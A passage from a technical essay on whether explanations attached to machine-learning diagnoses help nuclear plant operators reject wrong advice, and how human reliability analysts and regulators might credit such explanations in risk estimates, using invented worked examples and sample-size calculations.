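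This bears directly on Cho and Lee's interface. They reject presenting a single confirmed diagnosis, but the operator sees the alternatives and their confidence levels only after selecting the yellow panel. An operator who is sure of the answer has no reason to select it. A plant test could usefully record how often operators open the alternatives, particularly when the top diagnosis is wrong.

### Advice without a recommendation

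Since people tend to agree with a recommendation, designers could give them the analysis and leave out the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students in the vehicle task. Each student worked with and without recommendations, which were right 82.5 percent of the time. One group received no additional information, a second received the results of the calculation, and a third also saw how the program had reached those results.

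Students chose the correct vehicle in 89 percent of missions with the program's recommendations and 85 percent without. Following every recommendation would have been correct in 82.5 percent, so the students were not simply obeying the program, and together they did better than either did alone. The extra information improved accuracy only when a recommendation accompanied it, the opposite of what Gegoff and colleagues had predicted.

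These figures measure overall accuracy, so, as in the invented example, they may hide a change in how often people follow wrong advice. The experiment also tested directly whether students could find errors in the additional information. After each mission, those who had it judged whether it was accurate, and they were right 94 percent of the time without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. The difference is statistically significant and fits the idea that people study information more closely when they have to decide for themselves, but it's too small to matter much in practice.

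The information contained an error in about a third of missions, so a student who always answered "accurate" would have scored only about two-thirds. The high scores indicate that novices could find the errors when they had to give a judgement every time. Perhaps people accept some wrong advice in other experiments because nothing requires them to look for the error. Requiring an operator to confirm one independent reading before accepting a diagnosis might therefore catch more errors than a better explanation would, although it would take time and operators could start confirming the reading without checking it.

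### Why the results differ

Some studies do find that transparency helps people resist wrong advice. The convoy experiment described earlier is one, although its agent was wrong often enough to make people suspicious. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from correct advice.

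Part of the disagreement comes from weak comparisons. In the first ship experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took the navigation rules into account. Its advice on turns was right 87.5 percent of the time. The students followed 68 percent of its wrong advice, against 85 percent in a 2020 study without this instruction. The drop is large, but the instruction may not have caused it, because the 2020 study used different students and the researchers had since changed Caskade's algorithm. Each student also received only four wrong recommendations. The students followed 72 percent of the right advice on turns. The paper gives the 2020 rate as 66 percent in one place and 71 percent in another, perhaps because the two figures count different trials, so the gain may be six points or one.

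Wrong advice is also harder to study because there is less of it. In a block of 50 missions with an 80 percent reliable Recommender, each student sees 40 pieces of right advice and ten of wrong advice. Suppose that a student accepts right advice 90 percent of the time and rejects wrong advice 70 percent of the time. The standard errors of the two measured rates are

√(0.9 × 0.1/40) ≈ 0.05 and √(0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.14.

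The measured rate of rejecting wrong advice, which matters for catching errors, is about three times as noisy as the rate of accepting right advice. An experiment could easily detect a small gain in accepting right advice and miss an equal gain in rejecting wrong advice. A single study that finds no gain in rejecting wrong advice is therefore weaker evidence that explanations don't help, though the pooled analysis of six experiments did not find a gain either.

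Practice also affects whether an explanation helps. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display brought no benefit in the first block of missions, but by the last block, students who used it discriminated better and decided faster than those with the simpler display. An explanation that doesn't help at first may become useful once people learn where its errors show up. Licensed operators could have months to learn this, although a good program would give them few errors to learn from.

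Findings on speed depend on how hard the display is to read. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no additional information, 19.9 seconds with the results of the calculation, and 15.7 seconds when they could also see how the program had reached them. They were faster with both than with the results alone, probably because simple symbols spared them some of the work.

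In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret the output of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload, and helped them understand the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. But they took longer to understand its decisions when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses.

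The navigators represent control room operators better than students do, but the reported outcomes are awareness, workload and time, not how often navigators accepted right and wrong manoeuvres. Better understanding should help a professional reject a bad manoeuvre, but the student experiments are a reason not to assume it does.

### Explanations that don't describe the model

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed. The explanations in Loft's vehicle task were always faithful because the researchers designed the errors and the display together. For example, when the Recommender failed to account for the rain, the display left it out. An explanation that a second program calculates afterwards may be plausible, meaning that an engineer finds it sensible, without being faithful.

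The leak program shows how this can happen (the numbers are again invented). Its developers trained it on simulated leaks in which feedwater flow and humidity in the pump room always rose together. On a scale from 0 to 1, write f for the excess flow and h for the excess humidity. The trained network happens to use only humidity, so its leak score is

s = h,

and it reports a leak when s is above 0.5.

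The explanation program approximates the network with a simpler formula. In every training run f equals h, so the formula s = f reproduces the network's output perfectly, and the program outputs feedwater flow (f) as the reason. Any engineer would agree that a leak raises the flow, and nothing in the training data contradicts it.

One day the crew raises reactor power slightly while cleaners hose down the pump room. Feedwater flow is a little above its earlier level (f = 0.2), and humidity is high (h = 0.9). The network reports a leak because of the humidity, but the explanation lists feedwater flow as the reason. The operator checks the flow, finds it raised, and isolates a healthy line. If the explanation had listed humidity, the operator might have phoned the pump room.

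Here the explanation contributed to the error because it led the operator to check a reading that seemed to confirm the advice. Without the explanation, the operator might have checked several readings. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be worse than none, even if it names the right physical quantity for most real leaks.

Developers can test for this by setting f back to zero and leaving h at 0.9. The network's score stays at 0.9, so flow can't have been the reason for it. They can also compare the simpler formula's output with the network's for this case. The formula gives 0.2 and the network gives 0.9, so the display could warn the operator that the explanation doesn't reproduce the network's output. A broader check is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it wasn't describing what the network had learned.

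These tests are limited because changing one reading but not the others may create a combination that can't occur in a real plant, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it behaves in normal cases. Agreement between the formula and the network is also weak evidence, since they agreed perfectly in every training run.

Najar and Wang validated their explanations against engineering principles. This is worth doing, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible, and the flow explanation above would pass. A faithful explanation of a badly trained model ought to fail this test, because it would show the model relying on humidity or some other irrelevant reading. Developers who keep only the explanations that experts find reasonable may discard the ones that reveal the model's faults. An interpretable model doesn't need a test of faithfulness, because its explanation is the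 calculation it performs.

### The missing experiment with licensed operators

As of early October 2026, no published experiment seems to have varied the explanation attached to machine-learning advice for licensed nuclear operators and reported their responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. The evidence on reliance comes mostly from students who practised for less than an hour. Operators know the plant and could recognise an implausible diagnosis without an explanation, so they may follow less incorrect advice than students do. They may also reject more correct advice if the diagnosis is a fault they have never seen.

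Such an experiment would be difficult for the same reason that wrong advice is hard to study with students. If eight crews each complete four scenarios with a program that is right 95 percent of the time, they receive 32 diagnoses, of which one or two are wrong. To have enough errors to study, researchers would have to plant more, for example in one of four scenarios, but that would make crews even more wary than a simulator session already does.

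Researchers could limit this by giving each crew many correct diagnoses over several days of training and planting a single wrong one near the end. Each crew would then provide only one observation of wrong advice, so the study would need many crews. Cho and Lee plan to measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy when they test their interface in a simulator. If they include some wrong diagnoses and report accuracy on those separately, they could provide the first direct evidence on whether such a display helps operators reject bad advice.

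## Whether explainability can lower an estimated error probability

In the risk model for the plant with the leak program, the analyst has put the probability of the human failure event "Operators fail to isolate the leaking feedwater line" at about 0.02. The plant's owner wants a lower number because the vendor has added an explanation to the program. The owner argues that operators who can see the program's reasons will make fewer mistakes.

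In this event there really is a leak. The program gives right advice if it names the leak and wrong advice if it names something else, such as a drifting level sensor. (Operators who isolate a healthy line on bad advice cause a different event, which the analyst has to model separately.)

### The arguments for and against credit

An explanation could expose wrong advice. If it shows that the program diagnosed a level sensor fault mainly from the reading of an instrument that technicians are recalibrating that afternoon, the operators have a reason to look further. An explanation could also help operators understand the situation faster by showing them which readings to check, which leaves more time to isolate the line.

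Najar and Wang present explainable models as a way to make operators more reliable in accidents. Andreas Bye, who works on the Halden programme, is more guarded. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), he regards the inner workings of AI as a black box that operators probably can't see into, but thinks an AI system might still give the reasons for its conclusions. He would judge explainability by who the user is and what the user does with the output. By that standard, a good explanation of the leak diagnosis helps the operator decide whether to isolate the line, even if it reveals little about the network. None of them proposes a multiplier.

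The main worry on the other side is that an explanation can make wrong advice persuasive. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes operators who second-guess an AI system and operators who trust it completely. The latter effectively skip the check a human was supposed to provide. The student experiments on reliance give this worry some support, since seeing more of a program's calculation mostly didn't help people reject its wrong advice.

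There is also no operator data from which to derive a number. Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* warns that AI may create conflicts between the system and its operator, and finds that only a few studies focus on how the two interact. Frazer Nash and ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), which consultants wrote for the British regulator, says that many safety cases still rely on human reliability methods older than computer interfaces, and that these methods can perform poorly when analysts use them to quantify errors in working with computers.

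The two sides are arguing about different things. An explanation may well prevent errors even if the analyst has no basis for estimating how many. Since a lower error probability makes the plant look safer, the plant's owner should have to supply the evidence for it.

HRA researchers and regulators also differ on how much AI changes the analysis. Bye suspects that AI may not add any failure modes to those of ordinary automation, because the operator's role matters more than the technology. Methods that start from the human would then still work. The three regulators expect AI to fail in some ways that neither conventional systems nor people do. For the leak program, both could be right. An analyst can describe an operator misled by an explanation in the same terms as one misled by a faulty gauge, but error rates for faulty gauges are poor evidence of how often explanations mislead operators.

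### Splitting the probability by the quality of the advice

A single probability hides the conflict between the two effects. If *r* is the chance that the advice is right, the analyst can write

P(failure) = *r* × P(failure given right advice) + (1 − *r*) × P(failure given wrong advice).

Suppose that the program is right 95 percent of the time. Without an explanation, operators fail in 0.5 percent of cases when the advice is right and 30 percent when it is wrong, so

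P(failure) = 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.01975.

The table compares this with two possible effects of the explanation. All the figures are invented.

| Display | Failure given right advice | Failure given wrong advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.01975 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.01285 |
| Explanation that persuades | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.02285 |

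Overall, the persuasive explanation is worse than none, although it helps operators in the 95 percent of cases where the advice is right. The advice is wrong in only 5 percent of cases, but without an explanation these account for about three-quarters of all failures. By helping operators when the advice is right, the explanation lowers the overall failure probability by 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019. It cancels that reduction if it raises the failure rate with wrong advice by 0.0019/0.05 = 0.038, from 0.3 to about 0.34. A change that small would be very hard to detect in an experiment.

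A more accurate program can reverse the result. If its advice is right 99 percent of the time, the overall error probability is 0.00795 without an explanation and 0.00697 with the persuasive one. But the formula should use the program's accuracy during a real leak, perhaps at low power or with a failed instrument. If the program is right only 70 percent of the time in those conditions, the probability is 0.094 without an explanation, 0.062 with the other explanation and 0.122 with the persuasive one, so the analyst's assumption about accuracy affects the estimate more than the explanation does.

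That assumption is hard to defend. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and testing alone can't give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. They add that performance checks can quickly become obsolete when a system adapts to new data, so the 95 percent figure may hold only for last year's version. Bye is somewhat more hopeful about conventional machine learning, because developers can to some extent confirm that such a program gives the same output for the same input, and can treat it much like other software, whereas language models may invent answers. However, a program that gives consistent output can still be wrong.

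Bye also objects to the accuracy figures. AI engineers may be content with 94 percent accuracy, he writes, but nuclear process control needs failure rates around one in a million. Operators could not make up the difference by catching the errors. If 6 percent of the advice were wrong, they could miss no more than about one bad diagnosis in 60,000 for the combined failure rate to reach one in a million, but the lowest probability that the NRC's method assigns to a failure of understanding is one in a thousand.

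Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay active, which he calls a wild idea. By a rough calculation with the formula, if deliberate errors raised the share of wrong advice from 5 to 10 percent, operators would have to cut their failure rate with wrong advice from 0.3 to about 0.15 to keep the overall error probability from rising. Practising with deliberate errors in a training simulator would avoid adding wrong advice in the control room, though the habit of checking might fade afterwards.

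The analyst should also consider how often the crew would fail without the program. If operators who diagnose the leak from their own instruments have an error probability of 0.015, they do better than those given unexplained advice. The owner can't then claim the whole improvement from 0.01975 to 0.01285 as a gain in plant safety, because part of it only offsets the errors that the unexplained advice added.

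### What an opaque model triggers in IDHEAS-ECA

The transparency factor has no attribute for unexplained advice, so the analyst has to choose the closest of its four attributes. Three of them could apply to the leak program.

| Attribute | How an opaque model could trigger it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| SIC3, unpredictable behaviour | Operators can't tell how the diagnosis will change when a reading changes | Operators who can predict the diagnosis in cases they have not seen |
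| SIC4, hidden failure modes | A wrong diagnosis looks exactly like a right one | A display from which operators recognise wrong diagnoses |
| SIC1, unintended behaviour in special conditions | The program misses leaks at low power because its training data contained none | A better model, or a rule against using it at low power |

A ranking of sensor readings doesn't clearly remove any of these. It shows the operator which readings influenced one diagnosis, but SIC3 concerns predicting the next one. Operators might learn to do that after seeing many rankings, and the owner could test their predictions on new cases. SIC4 is harder to remove, because a ranking can look as sensible beside a wrong diagnosis as beside a correct one. A warning that the current readings are unlike anything in the training data would address it more directly. SIC1 is a defect in the program, which an explanation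 can't repair.

If the base value for understanding is 0.01, SIC3 and SIC4 together raise it to 0.03, and an explanation that removes only SIC3 lowers it to 0.02. Neither attribute affects decisionmaking, so they do not account for an operator who realises that the program could be wrong and follows it anyway.

Wrong advice fits better under the factor for information availability and reliability. The NRC sets the base value for understanding at 0.3 when key information is misleading. If the source could be unreliable and personnel are likely to recognise this, the value is 0.05. An owner could argue that the explanation moves wrong advice from the worse description to the milder one. After allowing for a scenario that the crew has trained for but rarely meets, the probabilities with wrong advice are

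1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.31 without the explanation, and

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.06 with it.

If 5 percent of the advice is wrong, and the probability of a failure of understanding is 0.01 when the advice is right, the overall probability of such a failure falls from about 0.025 to 0.012. This is a better argument for credit than removing SIC3, because it depends on operators recognising bad advice. But most of the student experiments did not find this benefit, so the owner would need to show it with operators.

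Changing the procedure might lower the estimate more than explainability would. When data may mislead and the procedure doesn't tell operators to look for confirmation, the NRC multiplies the probabilities of failure in understanding and decisionmaking by 30, which raises a base value of 0.01 to 0.3. A plant with this gap in its procedure could add one line telling operators to compare feedwater flow with steam flow before they act on a diagnosis. The analyst could then remove the published multiplier, and the operators would have a check that doesn't depend on the program.

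The owner might instead claim the explanation as a means of recovery, since it could help operators discover their mistake. The NRC warns that recovery is less likely when it relies on the same context as the original failure. An explanation appears with the advice and draws on the same readings, so it is a poor candidate. An independent flow alarm that sounds five minutes later is a much better one. An earlier NRC method supplied recovery factors of 2 to 20, but experts estimated them for licensed control-room crews following well-trained procedures.

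Analysts may eventually need a new attribute, such as "the explanation does not match what the program computed". The NRC accepts that new applications may require attributes its tables don't contain, and the tables' parent method has guidance on adding them. The new attribute would be easier to define than to weight, because without error rates its weight would start as another placeholder.

### No credit, a removed penalty or a multiplier

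The analyst can leave the estimate alone, remove a penalty for opacity, or go further and apply a multiplier below 1. Suppose the original estimate of 0.02 includes a doubling because operators can't predict the program, and nearly all the failures are failures of understanding. The last two columns compare each choice with the two possible true values from the split, 0.01285 and 0.02285.

| Treatment | Estimate | If the explanation exposes errors | If the explanation persuades |
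|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.02 | 1.6 times too high | 1.1 times too low |
| Penalty removed | 0.01 | 1.3 times too low | 2.3 times too low |
| Penalty removed and multiplier of 0.5 | 0.005 | 2.6 times too low | 4.6 times too low |

Giving no credit for explainability is a fair default, because the estimate stays close to the truth whichever way the explanation works. However, it gives owners less reason to buy a better display. Removing the penalty is reasonable once the owner has shown that the defect is gone, but in this example it would still make the plant look slightly safer than it is, even with the good explanation.

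Explainability may not lower the estimate, because an analyst who accepts the NRC's default entry for control room actions has already treated the program as transparent, leaving no penalty to remove. That default relies on operators' training, which is a much weaker reason to treat a machine learning program as transparent. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional systems and readily notice when one goes wrong, but can't do this with a black box.

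IDHEAS-ECA doesn't allow the multiplier of 0.5, though an owner could ask for it under the older SPAR-H method by calling the interface good. Someone might even cite data for it. In the 2023 vehicle experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, students with the fuller display rejected only half as much right advice. But that halving applies to right advice only. In the leak example it would give

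0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0174,

which is only 12 percent below the original 0.01975. Even if the students' result held for licensed operators, it would support a multiplier of about 0.88 for the whole event.

The analyst can also check whether the estimated error probability affects the plant's total risk. Blackett and colleagues, in their 2026 study of small modular reactors, expect high uncertainty in the first reliability analyses for such plants, and leave open how much of it regulators and owners should tolerate. For the leak event, the analyst could run the risk model with error probabilities of 0.005 and 0.05. If the total risk hardly changes, the analyst doesn't need to determine how much the explanation lowers the error probability.

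### How many runs a lower number needs

Suppose that the owner wants to prove that operators with the new display fail less than 1 percent of the time. The simplest demonstration is a long series of simulator runs without a failure. If the true probability were 0.01, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

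*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

or 299 runs. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 473. The owner also takes a considerable risk with such a test. A display with a true failure probability of 0.005, half the limit, would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time.

Runs by the same crew aren't independent. If each crew contributes four runs and the correlation between their results is 0.2, the number of runs has to grow by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 480.

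This would show that the failure probability is low, but not that the explanation lowered it, since operators with the plain display might do equally well. A multiplier is a claim about a difference. To tell a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.01 with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent level, the owner needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99)/0.01² ≈ 2,300

runs with each display. An experiment with eight crews and four scenarios each provides 32 runs, so the comparison would take about 144 such experiments. No laboratory will do that for one display.

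Splitting the event by whether the advice is right or wrong makes part of the problem manageable. When the advice is wrong, failures are common, so distinguishing an error probability of 0.3 from one of 0.2 takes only about 290 runs with each display. If wrong advice came up naturally in 5 percent of runs, collecting 290 cases would take 5,800 runs, so researchers would have to plant the errors. When the advice is right, distinguishing 0.005 from 0.003 would take more than 15,000 runs per display, but that difference hardly affects the total error probability. An owner with a limited budget should therefore spend nearly all of it on testing with wrong advice.

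Such a study would give the failure rate only for cases when the advice is wrong. The analyst would still have to multiply that rate by the share of advice that is wrong, which nobody has a method for estimating.

### Harder scenarios, pooled data and Bayesian updating

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by making the task harder. If adding a second fault and allowing less time raises the failure rates to 0.2 without the explanation and 0.1 with it, about 200 runs per display are enough. The analyst then assumes that if the explanation halves failures in the hard scenario, it also halves them in the ordinary one.

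The assumption fails if people make different mistakes in the two scenarios. Suppose 0.16 of the 0.2 error probability in the hard scenario comes from wrong diagnoses, and the explanation reduces this part to 0.06. In the ordinary scenario, only 0.005 of the 0.02 comes from wrong diagnoses, and the rest comes from slips and late actions. The same proportional reduction in wrong diagnoses would lower the total from 0.02 to about 0.017. Researchers need to record why each crew failed and compare the reasons before applying a ratio from one scenario to the other.

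Pooling data from many simulators could provide a sample size that one laboratory can't. The NRC collects results from operators' simulator training in a database called SACADA, with performance rated as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or deviating from the training objectives. The frequency of unsatisfactory performance is used as an error rate. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute runs a similar collection programme. Because training is ongoing, such databases can grow far larger than the data set from any experiment.

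Simulator training records are better suited to estimating error rates on common tasks than to testing whether explanations reduce errors. That test needs crews who used explained advice and crews who used the same advice without an explanation. Differences between a plant with the new display and a plant with the old one may come from training, procedures or instructors' standards. Plants could avoid this problem by switching the explanation on for a random half of their training sessions, which would take little extra work once the program was in the simulator. Even then, an unsatisfactory rating would not necessarily mean that the crew failed the action in the risk model.

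The NRC also has its own test facility, where novices and people with nuclear experience work on simplified versions of control room tasks. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) describe how a member of the research team plays the supervisor and keeps each run on a similar course, which usefully reduces variation between crews. They also say the facility's methods could help fill gaps in the data on errors of commission, which are wrong actions rather than omitted ones. Following bad advice often leads to this kind of error.

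But these experiments also show a difficulty with pooling results across groups. Participants worked with automation that either asked for their consent or, at the higher level, acted unless they objected. They responded faster with more automation, but only in some tasks, and their general attitude to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they worked with it. If novices and licensed operators differ in that attitude, a ratio from one group may not hold for the other.

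Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability for First-of-a-Kind Technologies*, argue that general results from simulator studies can provide the basis for a first reliability assessment of a new kind of plant, which has no operating experience. They also quote the opposing argument that only data from the actual context of a task should be used to predict failures in it. For explained advice, data borrowed from other settings are most useful for finding out how operators go wrong, which helps an analyst choose attributes even where the data can't supply a multiplier.

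Bayesian updating lets the analyst combine such indirect evidence with a small number of direct tests, but the result can depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Imagine two experts who both expect operators with the new display to fail 2 percent of the time. One is as sure as if she had seen one failure in 50 runs, and the other as if he had seen four in 200. The owner then completes 100 runs without a failure. Using beta distributions, a standard choice for this kind of problem, their new estimates are

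1/150 ≈ 0.0067 and 4/300 ≈ 0.0133.

After seeing the same 100 runs, the first expert now thinks there is a 78 percent chance that the true error probability is below 0.01, while the second thinks the chance is 35 percent. If the true error probability were still 0.02, 100 runs would go this well about one time in eight.

The NRC already estimates equipment reliability with Bayesian methods, and risk analysts widely accept the practice. Plants test the same kinds of pumps and valves repeatedly, so the data soon outweigh the starting assumptions. For explained advice, the estimate would depend mostly on expert opinion for years. An analyst who uses this approach should also publish the result for a sceptical starting distribution, and grant credit only if that result still shows a lower error probability.

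### What regulators ask for

The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC shows the questions an owner should expect to answer, though it contains no requirements or guidance. The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human involvement. If a failure could significantly affect safety and people can check the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust process for checking it. If people can't check it within a reasonable time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to back it up.

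The leak program could fall into either group. Operators have half an hour, so they can verify a diagnosis if comparing the flows and reading the second level sensor takes three minutes, but not if it takes 25. An explanation that points to the right readings could therefore change how regulators see the program. Researchers would need far fewer runs to measure a saving of several minutes than to measure a change in a rare failure. They would have to time the complete check, because operators may also save time by skipping parts of it.

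The three regulators discuss a similar example, a plant that wants an AI system to help reactor operators make decisions. No specific standard covers such a system. The regulators would expect the plant to identify the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, look for gaps that the AI creates, and find ways to manage the remaining risk. They also remind designers to use the simplest suitable technology. An ordinary alarm that compares feedwater flow with steam flow might find the leak without machine learning.

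Their questions about operators mostly concern what happens when the AI is wrong. How do people monitor it, and how does it monitor itself? Who notices that a person needs to step in, and how does that person take over and later hand control back? They suggest that displays may need to show the AI's uncertainty and sound an alarm when its performance is questionable, and that training may need to teach operators to spot its failures. A vendor who offers only a ranking of sensor readings has answered few of these questions.

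Nobody can quantify how often an AI component fails, so the regulators look for reliability in the surrounding system. Conventional equipment can restrict the AI's actions or provide an independent layer of protection. Bye likewise suggests that the safety claim may rest on traditional systems running in parallel, with no claim made for the AI. In the leak example, the owner could install the flow alarm beside the program and ask for credit for the alarm. HRA methods already have values for a task with a clear cue, so the analyst would not have to decide how much, if at all, the explanation lowers the error probability.

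The British approach may put more weight on the design process than on the estimated error probability. Frazer Nash and ONR conclude that methods for identifying and quantifying cognitive errors are not yet fully developed. An owner therefore has to show convincingly, with qualitative evidence, that designers looked systematically for possible errors and reduced them. For the leak program, this could mean listing the ways its explanations can mislead, redesigning the display, and showing that operators no longer make the mistakes found in earlier tests.

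Regulators have continued to prepare since then. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records a meeting on how existing American rules apply to AI, part of a series meant to prepare the staff for future safety reviews. Bye mentions RegLab, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project in which regulators explore new technology in a trial setting. He also notes that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a key concept, and asks whether people can oversee a system without insight into it. This is perhaps the best regulatory argument for providing explanations, but it does not support a lower error probability.

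Bye wants the same standards of verification and validation whatever technology is inside the system. Designers should decide early what the human and the AI each do, then test the two together in simulated conditions before the plant relies on them. Among the relevant standards, CNSC, ONR and NRC list an international one from 1995 on verifying and validating the design of main control rooms. Passing such a test is weaker evidence for a risk model than it may seem. If eight crews complete four scenarios each without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is

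1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09,

even if all 32 runs are independent. The display could pass and still have a failure probability nine times the 0.01 that the owner wants. If the program was right in all 32 runs, the test would also say nothing about wrong advice, and the owner might have to repeat it whenever the vendor retrains the model.
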